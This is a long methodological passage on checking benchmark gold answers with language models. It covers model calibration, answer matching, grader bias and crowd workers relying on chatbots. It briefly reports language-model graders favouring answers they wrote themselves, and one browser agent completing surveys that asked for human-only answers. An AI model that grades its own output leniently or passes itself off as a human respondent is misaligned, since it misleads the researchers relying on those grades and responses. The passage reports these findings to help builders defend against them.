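Newer models still do poorly on lists. On ListQA, where every answer has three to ten items, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did best among models without extended reasoning, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 36.5%. ListQA's questions are harder, and many ask for details about each item, such as who received an award and whether they won, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-4o. On questions that ask only for a list, GPT-5.4 scored 44.5%.

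When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave models the Wikipedia page the annotators had used, scores rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6% to 84.7%. Most of the difficulty is therefore in recalling the facts rather than listing them, so a builder who uses a model to check lists should give it the page.

### Telling whether the model knows a particular answer

Even a model with 60% accuracy would be an excellent checker if the builder knew which 60% to trust.

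The easiest way to find out whether a model knows an answer is to ask for its confidence along with the answer. In 2024, Wei and colleagues asked models for a best guess and a percentage confidence. Answers with higher stated confidence were right more often, but the percentages were consistently too high. Larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones, meaning that their stated confidence was closer to their accuracy.

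Overconfidence has outlasted those models. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces a table that the data company Scale AI published in May 2026 for a set of expert-level academic questions. It gives each model's accuracy and its calibration error, which is the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46% | 51 points |
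| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44% | 38 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36% | 47 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 4% | 80 points |

The stronger models have much smaller calibration errors, but not necessarily because they report lower confidence. Gemini's figures would fit an average confidence of about 97%, with less than half its answers correct. Nova Pro's would fit an average confidence of about 84%. If so, Gemini is better calibrated mainly because it answers more questions correctly. GPT-5.4 Pro's figures suggest an average confidence of about 82%, which is still nearly twice its accuracy. These questions are much harder than most factoid questions, and overconfidence tends to be worst on hard questions. Even so, a builder should test what "95% sure" means on their own questions before relying on it.

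Asking the same question several times works better. Wei and colleagues asked the models each SimpleQA question 100 times, at a setting that lets the answers vary, and took the most frequent answer. Answers that a model repeated more often were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, an early version of o1, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being right, so an answer it gave 80 times out of 100 was right about 80% of the time.

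For a hybrid check, a builder could take ten samples from the model instead of 100 and accept the worker's answer only if at least nine match it. At a tenth of a cent per sample, this costs about one cent per question, compared with $0.20 for another look-up. The check filters out wild guesses, which vary between attempts, but not mistakes the model learned from many web pages, because it will repeat those every time.

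Repetition is also less useful for yes-or-no questions. A model that leans towards "no" when it is unsure can easily give the same answer ten times in a row, though one that guesses at random rarely will. An open question is better. The builder can ask who the party's leader is and what gender that person is, instead of asking whether the leader is a woman. If the model gets the name wrong, its answer about the leader's gender shouldn't count as confirmation.

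The simplest filter is to let the model decline to answer, but some models decline far more often than others. Before Epoch AI changed its prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the SimpleQA Verified questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. The new prompt cut the average rate among the models that Epoch AI re-tested from 15% to under 1%. It didn't change what those models knew, so a low rate of declining doesn't show that a model knows the answers.

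The answers a model does give are not always reliable either. In Haas and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4 declined almost two thirds of the questions and was right on only 54% of the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nearly every question and got a slightly higher share of its answers right, although the comparison should have favoured Claude, which probably answered the questions that were easier for it.

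A builder can tell the model how sure it has to be. Wei and colleagues suggest a scoring rule that gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining and −*p* points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *c*, answering gains it *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) points on average, which is more than zero only if

*c* > *p*/(1 + *p*).

With *p* = 9, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Putting this rule in the prompt is better than a vague "say if you don't know", but it depends on the model's own estimate of *c*, which is usually too high. An instruction to answer everything, like the one in MoNaCo's prompt, suits Epoch AI's aim of measuring how much a model knows, but it doesn't suit checking benchmark answers.

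The strongest evidence comes from having the model search and cite a source. The model gives its answer with the page and sentence that support it, and a person or program can confirm that the sentence is on the page and contains the answer. This also helps with obscure and recent facts, where the other methods mostly show that the model lacks the answer.

Poor search can make a model's answers worse, though. On MoNaCo's long questions, Wolfson and colleagues found that GPT-4o's F1 score was 49% from memory and 59% when they gave it all the right documents, but only 37% when they gave it the top 20 results from BM25, a standard keyword search method. The researchers had told it to ignore irrelevant documents, but it evidently didn't do so reliably. Modern models that can run several searches and read the results probably do much better, judging by the near-perfect scores on SimpleQA Verified.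 However, a model with search may read the same page as the worker and repeat any mistake on it.

### A pilot on one's own questions

No published score can replace a test on the questions the builder actually has. The pilot needs a few hundred questions and should come before the main round of annotation:

1. Sort the questions by type, at least into yes-or-no questions, names, years, exact dates and other numbers. Separate recent or obscure subjects if there are many of them.
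2. Draw about 100 questions at random from each type. Hand-picked examples tend to be about things the builder has heard of, which the model will know too.
3. Have two people answer each question from sources, without seeing the model's answer. Have a third, more experienced person settle any differences.
4. Run the checking model with exactly the prompt and search settings planned for the real check. Take ten answers per question and record the stated confidence.
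5. Have a person compare the model's answers with the verified ones, so that mistakes by an automatic matcher don't affect the result.
6. Calculate accuracy for each type, then calculate it again for only those answers that the model repeated at least nine times or gave with high confidence.

For five types, steps 2 and 3 take 1,000 look-ups, which would cost $200 at MoNaCo's rate. The total would be higher, because careful work costs more and the third person must also be paid. By comparison, a full second pass over MoNaCo's factoid questions would have cost $16,400.

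A sample of 100 is enough to distinguish a good checker from a poor one. If the model gets 90 right, its true accuracy on that type of question is probably between 83% and 94%. With 270 right out of 300, the range narrows to 86% to 93%. A few of MoNaCo's long questions supply much of the data, so a random sample may contain many near-copies, such as questions about the genders of Nobel laureates, and then 100 questions provide less information than 100 unrelated ones would. The builder can avoid this by taking at most two or three questions from each long question, as long as they weight the results by how common each kind of question is.

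Having an ordinary worker answer the same sample under normal conditions would also provide the comparison between worker and model that the "near human" claim needed, and show which of the two is less reliable.

The accuracy the model needs depends on the type of answer. For names and exact dates, low accuracy mostly means more disputes. If the model gets 60% of exact dates right, at least 40% of them will go to a second worker, but the builder still avoids more than half of the second look-ups. If accuracy is much lower, the builder should switch on search or pay for two workers.

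Yes-or-no questions need a stricter test, with accuracy measured separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no". Suppose the pilot has 80 "no" questions and 20 "yes" questions, and the model gets 76 of the "no" questions and 8 of the "yes" questions right. Its overall accuracy is 84%, only 4 percentage points higher than if it had always answered "no". If a worker carelessly writes "no" where the answer is "yes", this model will agree with the worker 60% of the time. The builder should ask these questions in open form, give the model access to search, or send them all to a second worker.

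If the builder tries several thresholds for repetition and confidence and keeps the one that looks best, its measured accuracy in the pilot will be somewhat too high. The builder can avoid this by choosing the threshold on half of the sample and measuring accuracy on the other half. The builder needs to repeat the pilot when the model version, the prompt or the source of questions changes. This takes little work if the verified answers have been kept and new questions are needed only where the subject matter has changed.

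## Deciding whether two answers are the same

A person can compare the answers in a pilot, but the full check produces one pair of answers per question. For MoNaCo, that is more than 82,000 pairs, so an automatic matcher has to compare most of them.

The simplest matcher is a program that tests whether two pieces of text are identical. This is enough for yes-or-no questions, as long as the worker and the model can only write "yes" or "no". Using a language model to compare these answers would only add a chance of error.

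### Why text matching rejects correct answers

Names, dates and numbers are harder to compare because people write them in many ways. "Lionel Messi", "Leo Messi" and "Lionel Andrés Messi" all refer to the same footballer, and "8 September 2010" is the same day as "September 8, 2010". A program that compares characters finds no match in either case.

Wang and colleagues graded the same answers by hand and by text matching. On Natural Questions, an older system that searches for passages and writes a short answer scored 59.2% by exact matching and 68.9% by hand. Language models write longer answers, so the researchers used a looser rule that counts an answer as correct if the gold answer appears anywhere in it. GPT-4 still scored only 61.8% by that rule, 17 points below its score by hand. The looser rule seldom accepts a wrong answer, but it can do so when the gold answer appears only in a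 denial.

Code can fix many of these cases before any model is involved by converting all dates to one format, stripping commas from numbers and looking up known aliases. It can do little about answers that differ in their level of detail. One question asks where the greasers live in *The Outsiders*, and the gold answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". ChatGPT answered that they live on the East Side of town, which is true of the novel, but the human grader marked it incorrect. Wang and colleagues' guidelines accept a country as the answer to a "where" question unless the question calls for a state or city. A builder needs a rule like this, and workers need to see it, or many disputes will be about precision rather than facts.

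### Asking a language model instead

Wang and colleagues also tested an early model-based matcher, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In the prompt, they gave the model the question, the accepted gold answers and the answer to be graded, and asked whether that answer was correct according to the question and the gold answers.

On Natural Questions, a second person agreed with the human verdicts 95.5% to 96.8% of the time. GPT-3.5's verdicts matched the human ones on 93.6% of the short answers from the older search system, but on only 69.5% of Bing Chat's answers, which contained a lot of extra information. The looser text rule was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on three of the five sets of answers.

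Prompting GPT-3.5 to reason step by step raised its agreement on Bing Chat's answers from 69.5% to 80.4% but lowered its agreement on the short answers from 93.6% to 90.2%. Answers in a hybrid check should be short, so if the checking model writes out its reasoning, as GPT-4o did for MoNaCo, the builder should pass only the final answer to the matcher.

Newer matchers are much better. Wei and colleagues found 2 disagreements with SimpleQA's grader in 300 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.4%. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to grade one-sentence answers from five models. A person who labelled 250 of the answers to single-answer questions agreed with GPT-5 on 98.0% of them. Wang and colleagues' human graders agreed with each other slightly less often, though on different questions.

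Smaller models do less well. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b graded a sample of answers from a multilingual benchmark and matched the researcher-checked labels on 93% of them. When it was wrong, it had usually rejected a correct answer.

Agreement between several models is weaker evidence. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) used three models to grade short answers about early literacy, and pairs of models agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of the English answers. The models were fairly consistent, but all three could still have accepted the same wrong answer.

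### A false match costs more than a false mismatch

A matcher can make two kinds of mistake. In a false mismatch, it treats two forms of the same answer as different, and the builder pays for another look-up. The second worker usually uses the same Wikipedia page as the first and often copies the name in the same form, so the mistake is unlikely to happen twice. In a false match, the matcher treats two different answers as the same. The worker's answer then becomes the gold answer without another check, even if it is wrong.

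Suppose the worker is wrong and the checking model is right on 6.8% of questions. The check is meant to catch these errors, but a matcher with a 3% false-match rate would miss 3% of them, or about 0.2% of all questions. In a benchmark of MoNaCo's size, that would leave about 170 wrong gold answers.

Suppose the worker and the model give the same answer on 60,000 questions. A 3% false-mismatch rate sends 1,800 of them to a second worker, which costs $360. If a stricter matcher had half as many false matches and twice as many false mismatches, the builder would pay another $360 to remove about 85 wrong gold answers. That is roughly $4 per error removed, which is worth paying, so the builder should prompt the matcher to reply "no" when in doubt.

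A single agreement figure doesn't show whether a matcher makes more false matches or more false mismatches. GPT-5's 98.0% agreement means five disagreements in 250 answers. The five models were right on about 77% of the questions on average, so the sample probably contained fewer than 60 wrong answers. GPT-5 accepted nearly 9% of those if all five disagreements were false matches, and none if they were all false mismatches.

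Two studies make it possible to separate the mistakes. Wang and colleagues give the counts for Natural Questions. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested three models as matchers on 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar cells. They calculated the correct answers from a database and gave each model the correct answer and the permitted margin.

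| Matcher | Study | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text matching | Wang and colleagues | 4% | 20% |
| BERTScore | Wang and colleagues | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | Wang and colleagues | 12% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | Han and colleagues | 17.0% | 7.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | Han and colleagues | 10.3% | 16.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Han and colleagues | 0.1% | 2.3% |

BERTScore measures how similar two texts are in meaning, which makes it a poor choice for this job. Two different years, or two politicians from the same state, are similar in meaning but are different answers. Text matching rarely accepts different answers as the same, but it rejects many matching answers that are worded differently. Claude Opus 5.5 makes fewer errors of both kinds, although its task was easier in one way because the prompt stated how far apart two numbers could be and still count as the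 same. The two small Qwen models ran on a single consumer graphics card, but the saving isn't worth it when running a strong model on every pair costs a small fraction of the workers' pay.

### Near-miss numbers, extra facts and hedges

To find the answers that SimpleQA's grading prompt handled worst, Haas and colleagues had a model grade each answer ten times, with a setting that makes its output vary a lot. They read the answers whose grades varied most, then changed the prompt for SimpleQA Verified to deal with the patterns they found.

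Numbers close to the gold answer were graded inconsistently under the original prompt, which required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. For example, one question asks how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913. The gold answer is 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour. Haas and colleagues replaced the rule with an acceptable range written into each gold answer. The gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 became "8282 (acceptable range: anything between 8199 and 8365)", so 8,333 is now correct.

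The width of the range depends on the kind of number. Counts up to 50 and inherently exact quantities, which made up 44% of the roughly 200 classified answers, have to match exactly. Most quantities from 51 to 10,000 get a margin of about 1%, and larger ones about 5%. Benchmarks that copy these margins should not apply them to years, because 1% of 1974 is almost 20 years. SimpleQA Verified avoids this problem by treating dates as a separate type of answer.

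Ranges that suit scoring can be too wide for checking. The gold answer for the length of the 1989 Cape Town Cycle Tour is 105 km, with a range of 103 to 107. The new grader accepts one model's answer of 103 km, which is reasonable when scoring a model. But if a worker writes 105 and the checking model writes 103, one of them may have found a better source, and another look-up costs only $0.20. The builder can use a narrow margin for the check and add a wider one to the gold answer afterwards.

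Extra facts also caused grading errors. When asked who governed Assam from 16 February to 27 May 1949, a model correctly named Sri Prakasa but added that he served until May 1950. The new prompt tells the grader to grade only the part that answers the question and ignore other details unless they contradict the gold answer. It also covers gold answers that contain more than the question asks for. If the question is which episode of *Grey's Anatomy* contains a wedding, either "Season 7, Episode 20" or the title "White Wedding" is enough. A matcher must therefore be given the question, because the two answers alone don't show that they refer to the same episode.

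**Hedged answers** are dangerous in a hybrid check because an answer such as "1974 or 1975" can match whichever year the worker wrote. Under the new prompt, a model may mention several candidates but has to commit to one. Otherwise, the grader marks the question as not attempted. Under Goloburda and colleagues' stricter prompt, the grader marks "X or Y" as incorrect unless every candidate is right. Whether a hedged answer is marked as not attempted or incorrect, the question should go to a second worker. The same applies to the remaining patterns that Haas and colleagues describe, in which a model says that the information doesn't exist or is hard to find.

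### Comparing two answers and judging one

A builder could save one call by showing the model the worker's answer and asking whether it is correct. But the model would then need to know the fact, whereas to compare two answers it needs to know about aliases, units and date formats.

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reference answer affects a model's grading. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Experts graded 1,200 answers from six models. Five of those models then graded the answers with no reference answer, with one the grading model had written itself, and with one written by a person.

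The researchers also knew which questions each grading model had answered correctly. GPT-4o's chance-corrected agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) depended heavily on this:

| Questions | No reference | GPT-4o's own answer | Human-written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o had answered correctly | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o had answered incorrectly | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |

On questions that GPT-4o got wrong, the value rose from 0.16 without a good reference to 0.81 with one. The uncertainty of about 0.14 in either direction is far too small to explain that rise. GPT-4o could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones on these questions until it had a good reference, and then it graded them well. A small model with human-written references could grade better than GPT-4o without them.

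The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five grading models reached an average kappa of 0.69 with human-written references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own answers, which experts had verified. They reached 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that people had deliberately made wrong. A grader with a wrong gold answer can therefore do worse than a grader with none, which is another reason to care about errors in gold answers.

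Han and colleagues found the same weakness in a much newer model on questions about solar cells. When Claude Opus 5.5 wasn't given the correct answer, it accepted 11.1% of the wrong answers and rejected 30.7% of the right ones, compared with 0.1% and 2.3% when it was. Retrieved passages from the literature barely helped. Many of these questions ask for medians or counts across many papers, which eight passages can't settle. A passage should help much more with a factoid question, because one sentence often contains the answer.

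GPT-4o's poor result with its own answer as the reference isn't a problem for the hybrid check. If the worker is right and the checking model is wrong, the builder wants the verdict "different", because it sends the question to a second worker. The problem arises when the matcher judges whether an answer is correct instead of comparing it with the reference. Wang and colleagues give the example of a question asking for the first chief minister of West Bengal. The gold answer was Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, but GPT-3.5 marked Bidhan Chandra Roy as correct. The researchers suspect that it relied on its own knowledge and overlooked the gold answer. Krumdick and colleagues saw graders mark a correct answer as correct even though the reference was wrong. That is welcome when scoring a model, but in a hybrid check it would record a disagreement as a match.

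### Setting up the matcher

The prompt should state that either or both answers may be wrong, and that the matcher's only task is to decide whether they agree at the level of detail the question requires. Many grading prompts label one answer as correct and the other as the model's. Those labels suit scoring but not a hybrid check, where nobody yet knows which answer is right.

It is also sensible to use different models for answering and matching. MoNaCo used GPT-4o for both. Krumdick and colleagues found that models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had written it themselves, especially when they had no reference answer or only one they had generated. A model that matches its own answer against a worker's may similarly be too likely to count the two as the same, either because it identifies the answer as its own or because it would give that answer again. This is an inference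 from grading, and the effect could be small when the model only compares two answers.

A matcher can also be biased against a model it is related to. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) used a grader built from one of the models under test. Compared with human grades, the grader undervalued that model's free-text answers more than any other model's. A benchmark builder therefore can't correct for a related matcher by assuming that it is lenient, and it is better to use a matcher from another developer.

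*The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* describes a way to test, without human labels, whether a grader favors models from its own developer. It counts how often each of three graders accepts an answer that the other two reject, and compares the rate for that developer's models with the rate for other models. A benchmark builder could similarly run three matchers on a sample of answer pairs and see whether the one related to the checking model finds more matches than the other two.

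Hiding the source of each answer and shuffling the answers costs nothing. Han and colleagues labelled answers with random codes so that the grader couldn't see which system had produced them. When Krumdick and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers, they ran every pair in both orders and recorded a tie if the choice changed. A hybrid check could similarly accept a match only if the matcher returns "yes" in both orders. A second call for each of the roughly 42,000 MoNaCo questions that aren't yes-or-no would cost about $42, at a tenth of a cent per call.

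Repeating the call in the same order would achieve less. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 300 of the solar-cell answers with the correct answers in view, 99.7% of its verdicts stayed the same, so it would mostly repeat its mistakes. A second matcher from another developer is more likely to catch those mistakes.

Before the main run, the builder should test the matcher on pairs that are easy to confuse, such as neighbouring years, a father and son with the same name, or a novel and its film adaptation. If it accepts none of 300 such pairs, its false-match rate on pairs like these is probably below 1%. Testing it on another 100 pairs that give the same answer in different forms will show roughly how many needless look-ups to expect. The pilot can supply some pairs of each kind.

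## Keeping the worker's answer independent of the model

Even a perfect matcher shows only that two answers agree, and that agreement is evidence that the answer is correct only if the worker found it without a model's help. Suppose GPT-4o names the wrong composer for *The Glass Ferry*. A worker who reads the film's Wikipedia page will disagree, but one who asks ChatGPT may well get the same wrong name. In that case, the check accepts the wrong answer, and the builder has paid the worker $0.20 without getting independent evidence.

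Some workers paste the question into a chatbot. Others use a model unintentionally, because search engines now often show an AI-written summary above the results, and a worker can read the answer there. The benchmark's builder can also make the worker's answer depend on the model by showing workers the checking model's answer and asking them to confirm it. MoNaCo's workers didn't see GPT-4o's answer, but they worked online, where they could have used chatbots or read search summaries.

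### How often workers use chatbots

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model to summarise research abstracts. This was the first well-known estimate of such use, and it is now mainly of historical interest. Summarising is slow for people and easy for models, so the estimate is a poor guide to how many workers would use a model to look up a date.

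Newer figures depend heavily on the platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, in July and August 2025. They flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of those on Mechanical Turk for admitting to using a model or for copying and pasting in a way that suggested it. Each group had only about 50 participants, so the 8% is four people, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

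Everyone in that survey had an approval rating above 98%. MoNaCo, which also used Mechanical Turk, required a rating above 95%, so this requirement probably did little to keep out chatbot users. Its trial round was a better filter. Because the researchers had picked the ten workers for good work, the 83.7% figure can't be assumed to apply to them.

For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly, and matched the message times to 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1% of the submissions, with no detectable increase between December 2022 and February 2026. The true share of AI-assisted submissions could be higher, because three quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, whose histories the researchers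 didn't have. AI summaries that workers read in a search engine wouldn't appear in a ChatGPT history either.

Workers also varied widely around this average. About two thirds of the 408 had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but 21 of them accounted for 64% of assisted submissions. This matters for a benchmark with few workers, such as MoNaCo, whose ten workers answered more than 8,000 factoid questions each on average. A single habitual chatbot user could have supplied a tenth of its gold answers.

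Workers also submit assisted answers on factual tasks. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge, reading comprehension or reasoning, and about half involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's detector doesn't screen.

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers. Of the 120 who said when crowd workers' use of a model is acceptable, ten named factual or other non-subjective tasks. This is reasonable if a benchmark builder only wants correct answers and has another way to verify them. But it defeats the purpose of a hybrid check, where the worker's answer is supposed to test the model's.

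### Instructions, blocked pasting and detection

Asking workers not to use a model helps somewhat. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, tried different combinations of requests and obstacles on 720 Prolific workers who were summarising abstracts:

| Measure | Estimated model use |
|---|---|
| None | 27.6% |
| Explicit request not to use a model | 24.0% |
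| Blocked copying and pasting | 24.1% |
| Both | 15.8% |

A vaguer request for human-written answers had no visible effect on its own. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used a model was also unreliable, since only 11 of the 31 who met strict criteria for model use admitted it.

In Xu and Malkin's survey on Prolific, the share of participants flagged for using a model was zero when they were explicitly asked not to use one, compared with 8% otherwise. With 50 people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin blocked pasting but estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a model. Useless answers also replaced some of the copying, with 29.4% of participants now giving answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

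Blocking paste should work even less well for factoid questions, because a worker can type "1974" as quickly as paste it and can retype a short question into a chatbot. It would also hinder honest workers who need to paste a sentence from Wikipedia as evidence.

Detecting model use is also difficult. Xu and Malkin looked for copied and pasted passages of at least ten words, so their check would miss a copied name or date. Completion speed is a poor sign. Among the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed model use, 28 cited unusually fast completion. But the suspected model users in the drone survey took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, though the difference was not statistically significant.

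Workers are seldom denied payment for using AI, even when the instructions clearly prohibit it. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 AI-assisted submissions for which the instructions prohibited AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay. The researchers had paid for all 60.

A request for human answers is still worth including because it is free and stops some browser agents, programs that fill in web pages for a user. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three of them on a version of the survey that included such a request. Gemini and Claude each refused all 30 times, while Perplexity's agent completed the survey in 7 of 30 attempts. A builder can't count on newer agents to behave the same way.

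### What happens when workers see a suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect of showing workers a model's answer and asking them to correct it. The study used 410 crowd workers, who produced more than 7,000 annotations.

Workers labeled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. They chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and could apply several to an excerpt. Five people annotated each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. A control group saw no suggestions, while other groups saw GPT-4's labels in one of three forms: a plain list of "suggested tags", the same list marked as coming from AI, or labels already highlighted in the interface. The researchers repeated the plain-list version with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations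 in Boston.

The suggestions did not save time. Workers on the New York excerpts took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers with suggestions reported more confidence and a better understanding of the task, but they failed the comprehension checks about as often as those without.

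The workers largely took the suggestions. The majority's labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% in the control group and by 81% to 87% in the groups that saw GPT-4's labels. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI therefore did little to protect their independence. For labels that all five workers chose, the overlap rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance. Someone who saw only the finished labels could easily have mistaken this unanimity for a sign of reliability.

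Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against both sets of human labels. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against labels from workers who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers used labels made with Llama's suggestions. The models' own labels were the same in both comparisons. The control group also found "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in fewer excerpts, 4 compared with 19 for workers who had GPT-4's list.

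The task was subjective, and unaided workers often disagreed about the labels, so the experiment can't show that the suggestions made the labels worse. Some suggestions may have pointed to themes that workers had missed. A factoid question has one correct answer that a worker can look up, so a wrong suggestion ought to be easier to resist.

### When the model is convincingly wrong

Experiments suggest that people are poor at resisting wrong suggestions on questions of fact. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Some saw ChatGPT's verdict with a short explanation. These workers were right 87% of the time when ChatGPT was right, but only 35% of the time when it was wrong. Workers without help were right 49% of the time on the claims ChatGPT got wrong.

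Workers who saw only Wikipedia passages got 54% of those difficult claims right, while workers who also saw ChatGPT's explanation got 43%. With 16 people in each group, the difference is uncertain, but it doesn't support the idea that showing workers a source next to the model's suggestion makes the suggestion harmless.

Showing people arguments for both sides raised their accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims that ChatGPT had judged wrongly, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on the others. Designs such as *Double Triangle Annotation*, which shows people two conflicting outputs, could have the same drawback.

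ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023 and will be wrong less often, but people still follow wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from an invented model called Theta. They controlled whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

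| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The right-hand column overstates Theta's influence, because many participants would have picked the wrong answer anyway. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. Comparing the rows is more informative. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether or not it was right, while sources on their own reduced agreement with wrong answers. The sources might have helped more if more people had read them, but 189 of the 308 never opened one.

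AI summaries in search engines differ from these designs because they appear without anyone asking for them. The closest experiment is in Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). The researchers chose questions about small visual details in films because the AI usually got them wrong, and participants could decline to answer any question. Without AI, participants declined 35% of the time. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, they declined 1% of the time and got 7% of the questions right. Paying them ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten cents for each wrong one raised the share they declined to 7% and the share they got right to 14%.

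The questions were meant to trip people up, so these percentages don't show how often search summaries mislead people. The drop in declined questions still suggests that a worker who has just read a confident summary may be less willing to use MoNaCo's "unanswerable" label.

### When both rely on the same page

A worker who never uses a chatbot can still make the same mistake as the model. Suppose *The Glass Ferry* came out in 1975 but its Wikipedia page says 1974. The worker copies the wrong date, and GPT-4o has learned it from the same page or from sites that copied it. The answer then looks very well supported, because the worker has cited a page and a sentence, and the model would give the same date in all ten of ten samples.

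Disagreement between the worker and the model doesn't necessarily expose the error either. If GPT-4o had learned the correct date from another source, a second worker would look the question up. But MoNaCo's workers all use the English Wikipedia, so the second worker would also find 1974, and the correct date would be outvoted two to one.

Si and colleagues gave people and ChatGPT the same ten Wikipedia passages for each claim. When the passages lacked some of the necessary evidence, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 67.6%, and people who read the passages also did worse. People and ChatGPT failed on the same questions even though the passages were only incomplete, not mistaken, which makes agreement between a worker and a model less informative.

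A benchmark builder can define the gold answer as whatever Wikipedia says. For *QAMPARI*, a benchmark of questions with many answers, Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues (2022) did roughly this by asking workers whether linked Wikipedia pages supported each answer. This definition is fair if the models under test receive the same pages, but unfair to a closed-book model that knows the correct answer where Wikipedia is wrong.

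### Countermeasures

Most importantly, workers should submit their answer before they see any model output. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, a short essay on using models as graders, warns that people who see the model's verdict first tend to approve it, especially under time pressure. The essay also notes that grading without support is hard when the criteria are complex, but that objection hardly applies when the answer is a name or a date. If the builder wants workers to reconsider after seeing the model's answer, the interface should store the original answer and accept a change only with new evidence. Collecting answers first removes the influence of the builder's interface, but not that of chatbots or search summaries that workers may see while looking for the answer.

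Requiring a source page and sentence makes chatbots less useful to workers. A worker who got the wrong composer from a chatbot now has to find a sentence that names that person as the composer, and will probably notice the mistake. A program can confirm that the sentence appears on the page, but the sentence may mention the person in another role. Amouyal and colleagues give the example of the Wikipedia page for *The Goonies*, which mentions Steven Spielberg mostly in roles other than screenwriter. They used a language model to test whether the text supported each answer, which removed 70% of such false matches and only 7.5% of the correct ones. Neither test can detect a false statement in the source.

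The builder can also link workers directly to the relevant Wikipedia page, as QAMPARI did, so they have less reason to use a search engine and see its AI summary.

Planted errors test whether workers are paying attention. QAMPARI's 24 workers checked 30,259 proposed answers, nearly all of them correct, so a worker could have approved everything without checking and still been right most of the time. Amouyal and colleagues inserted wrong answers in 10% of cases and rejected workers who failed to spot them. They also reviewed 5% of the answers workers approved and all the answers workers marked as incorrect.

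In a hybrid check, workers write their own answers, so the builder can't test them by showing them a false one. The builder can instead insert questions that the model got wrong in the pilot and whose correct answers people have already verified. A pilot of 500 questions in which the model got 60% right would supply 200 of these. A worker who gives the model's exact wrong answer to several of them is probably copying from a model. The builder should choose questions whose answers are names or exact dates, because anyone who gets a yes-or-no question wrong will give the same wrong answer as the model.

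The number of planted questions determines how much copying they can reveal. If a worker copies a share *q* of their answers, and the chatbot always gives the same wrong answers as the checking model, the chance that none of *n* planted questions exposes the worker is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

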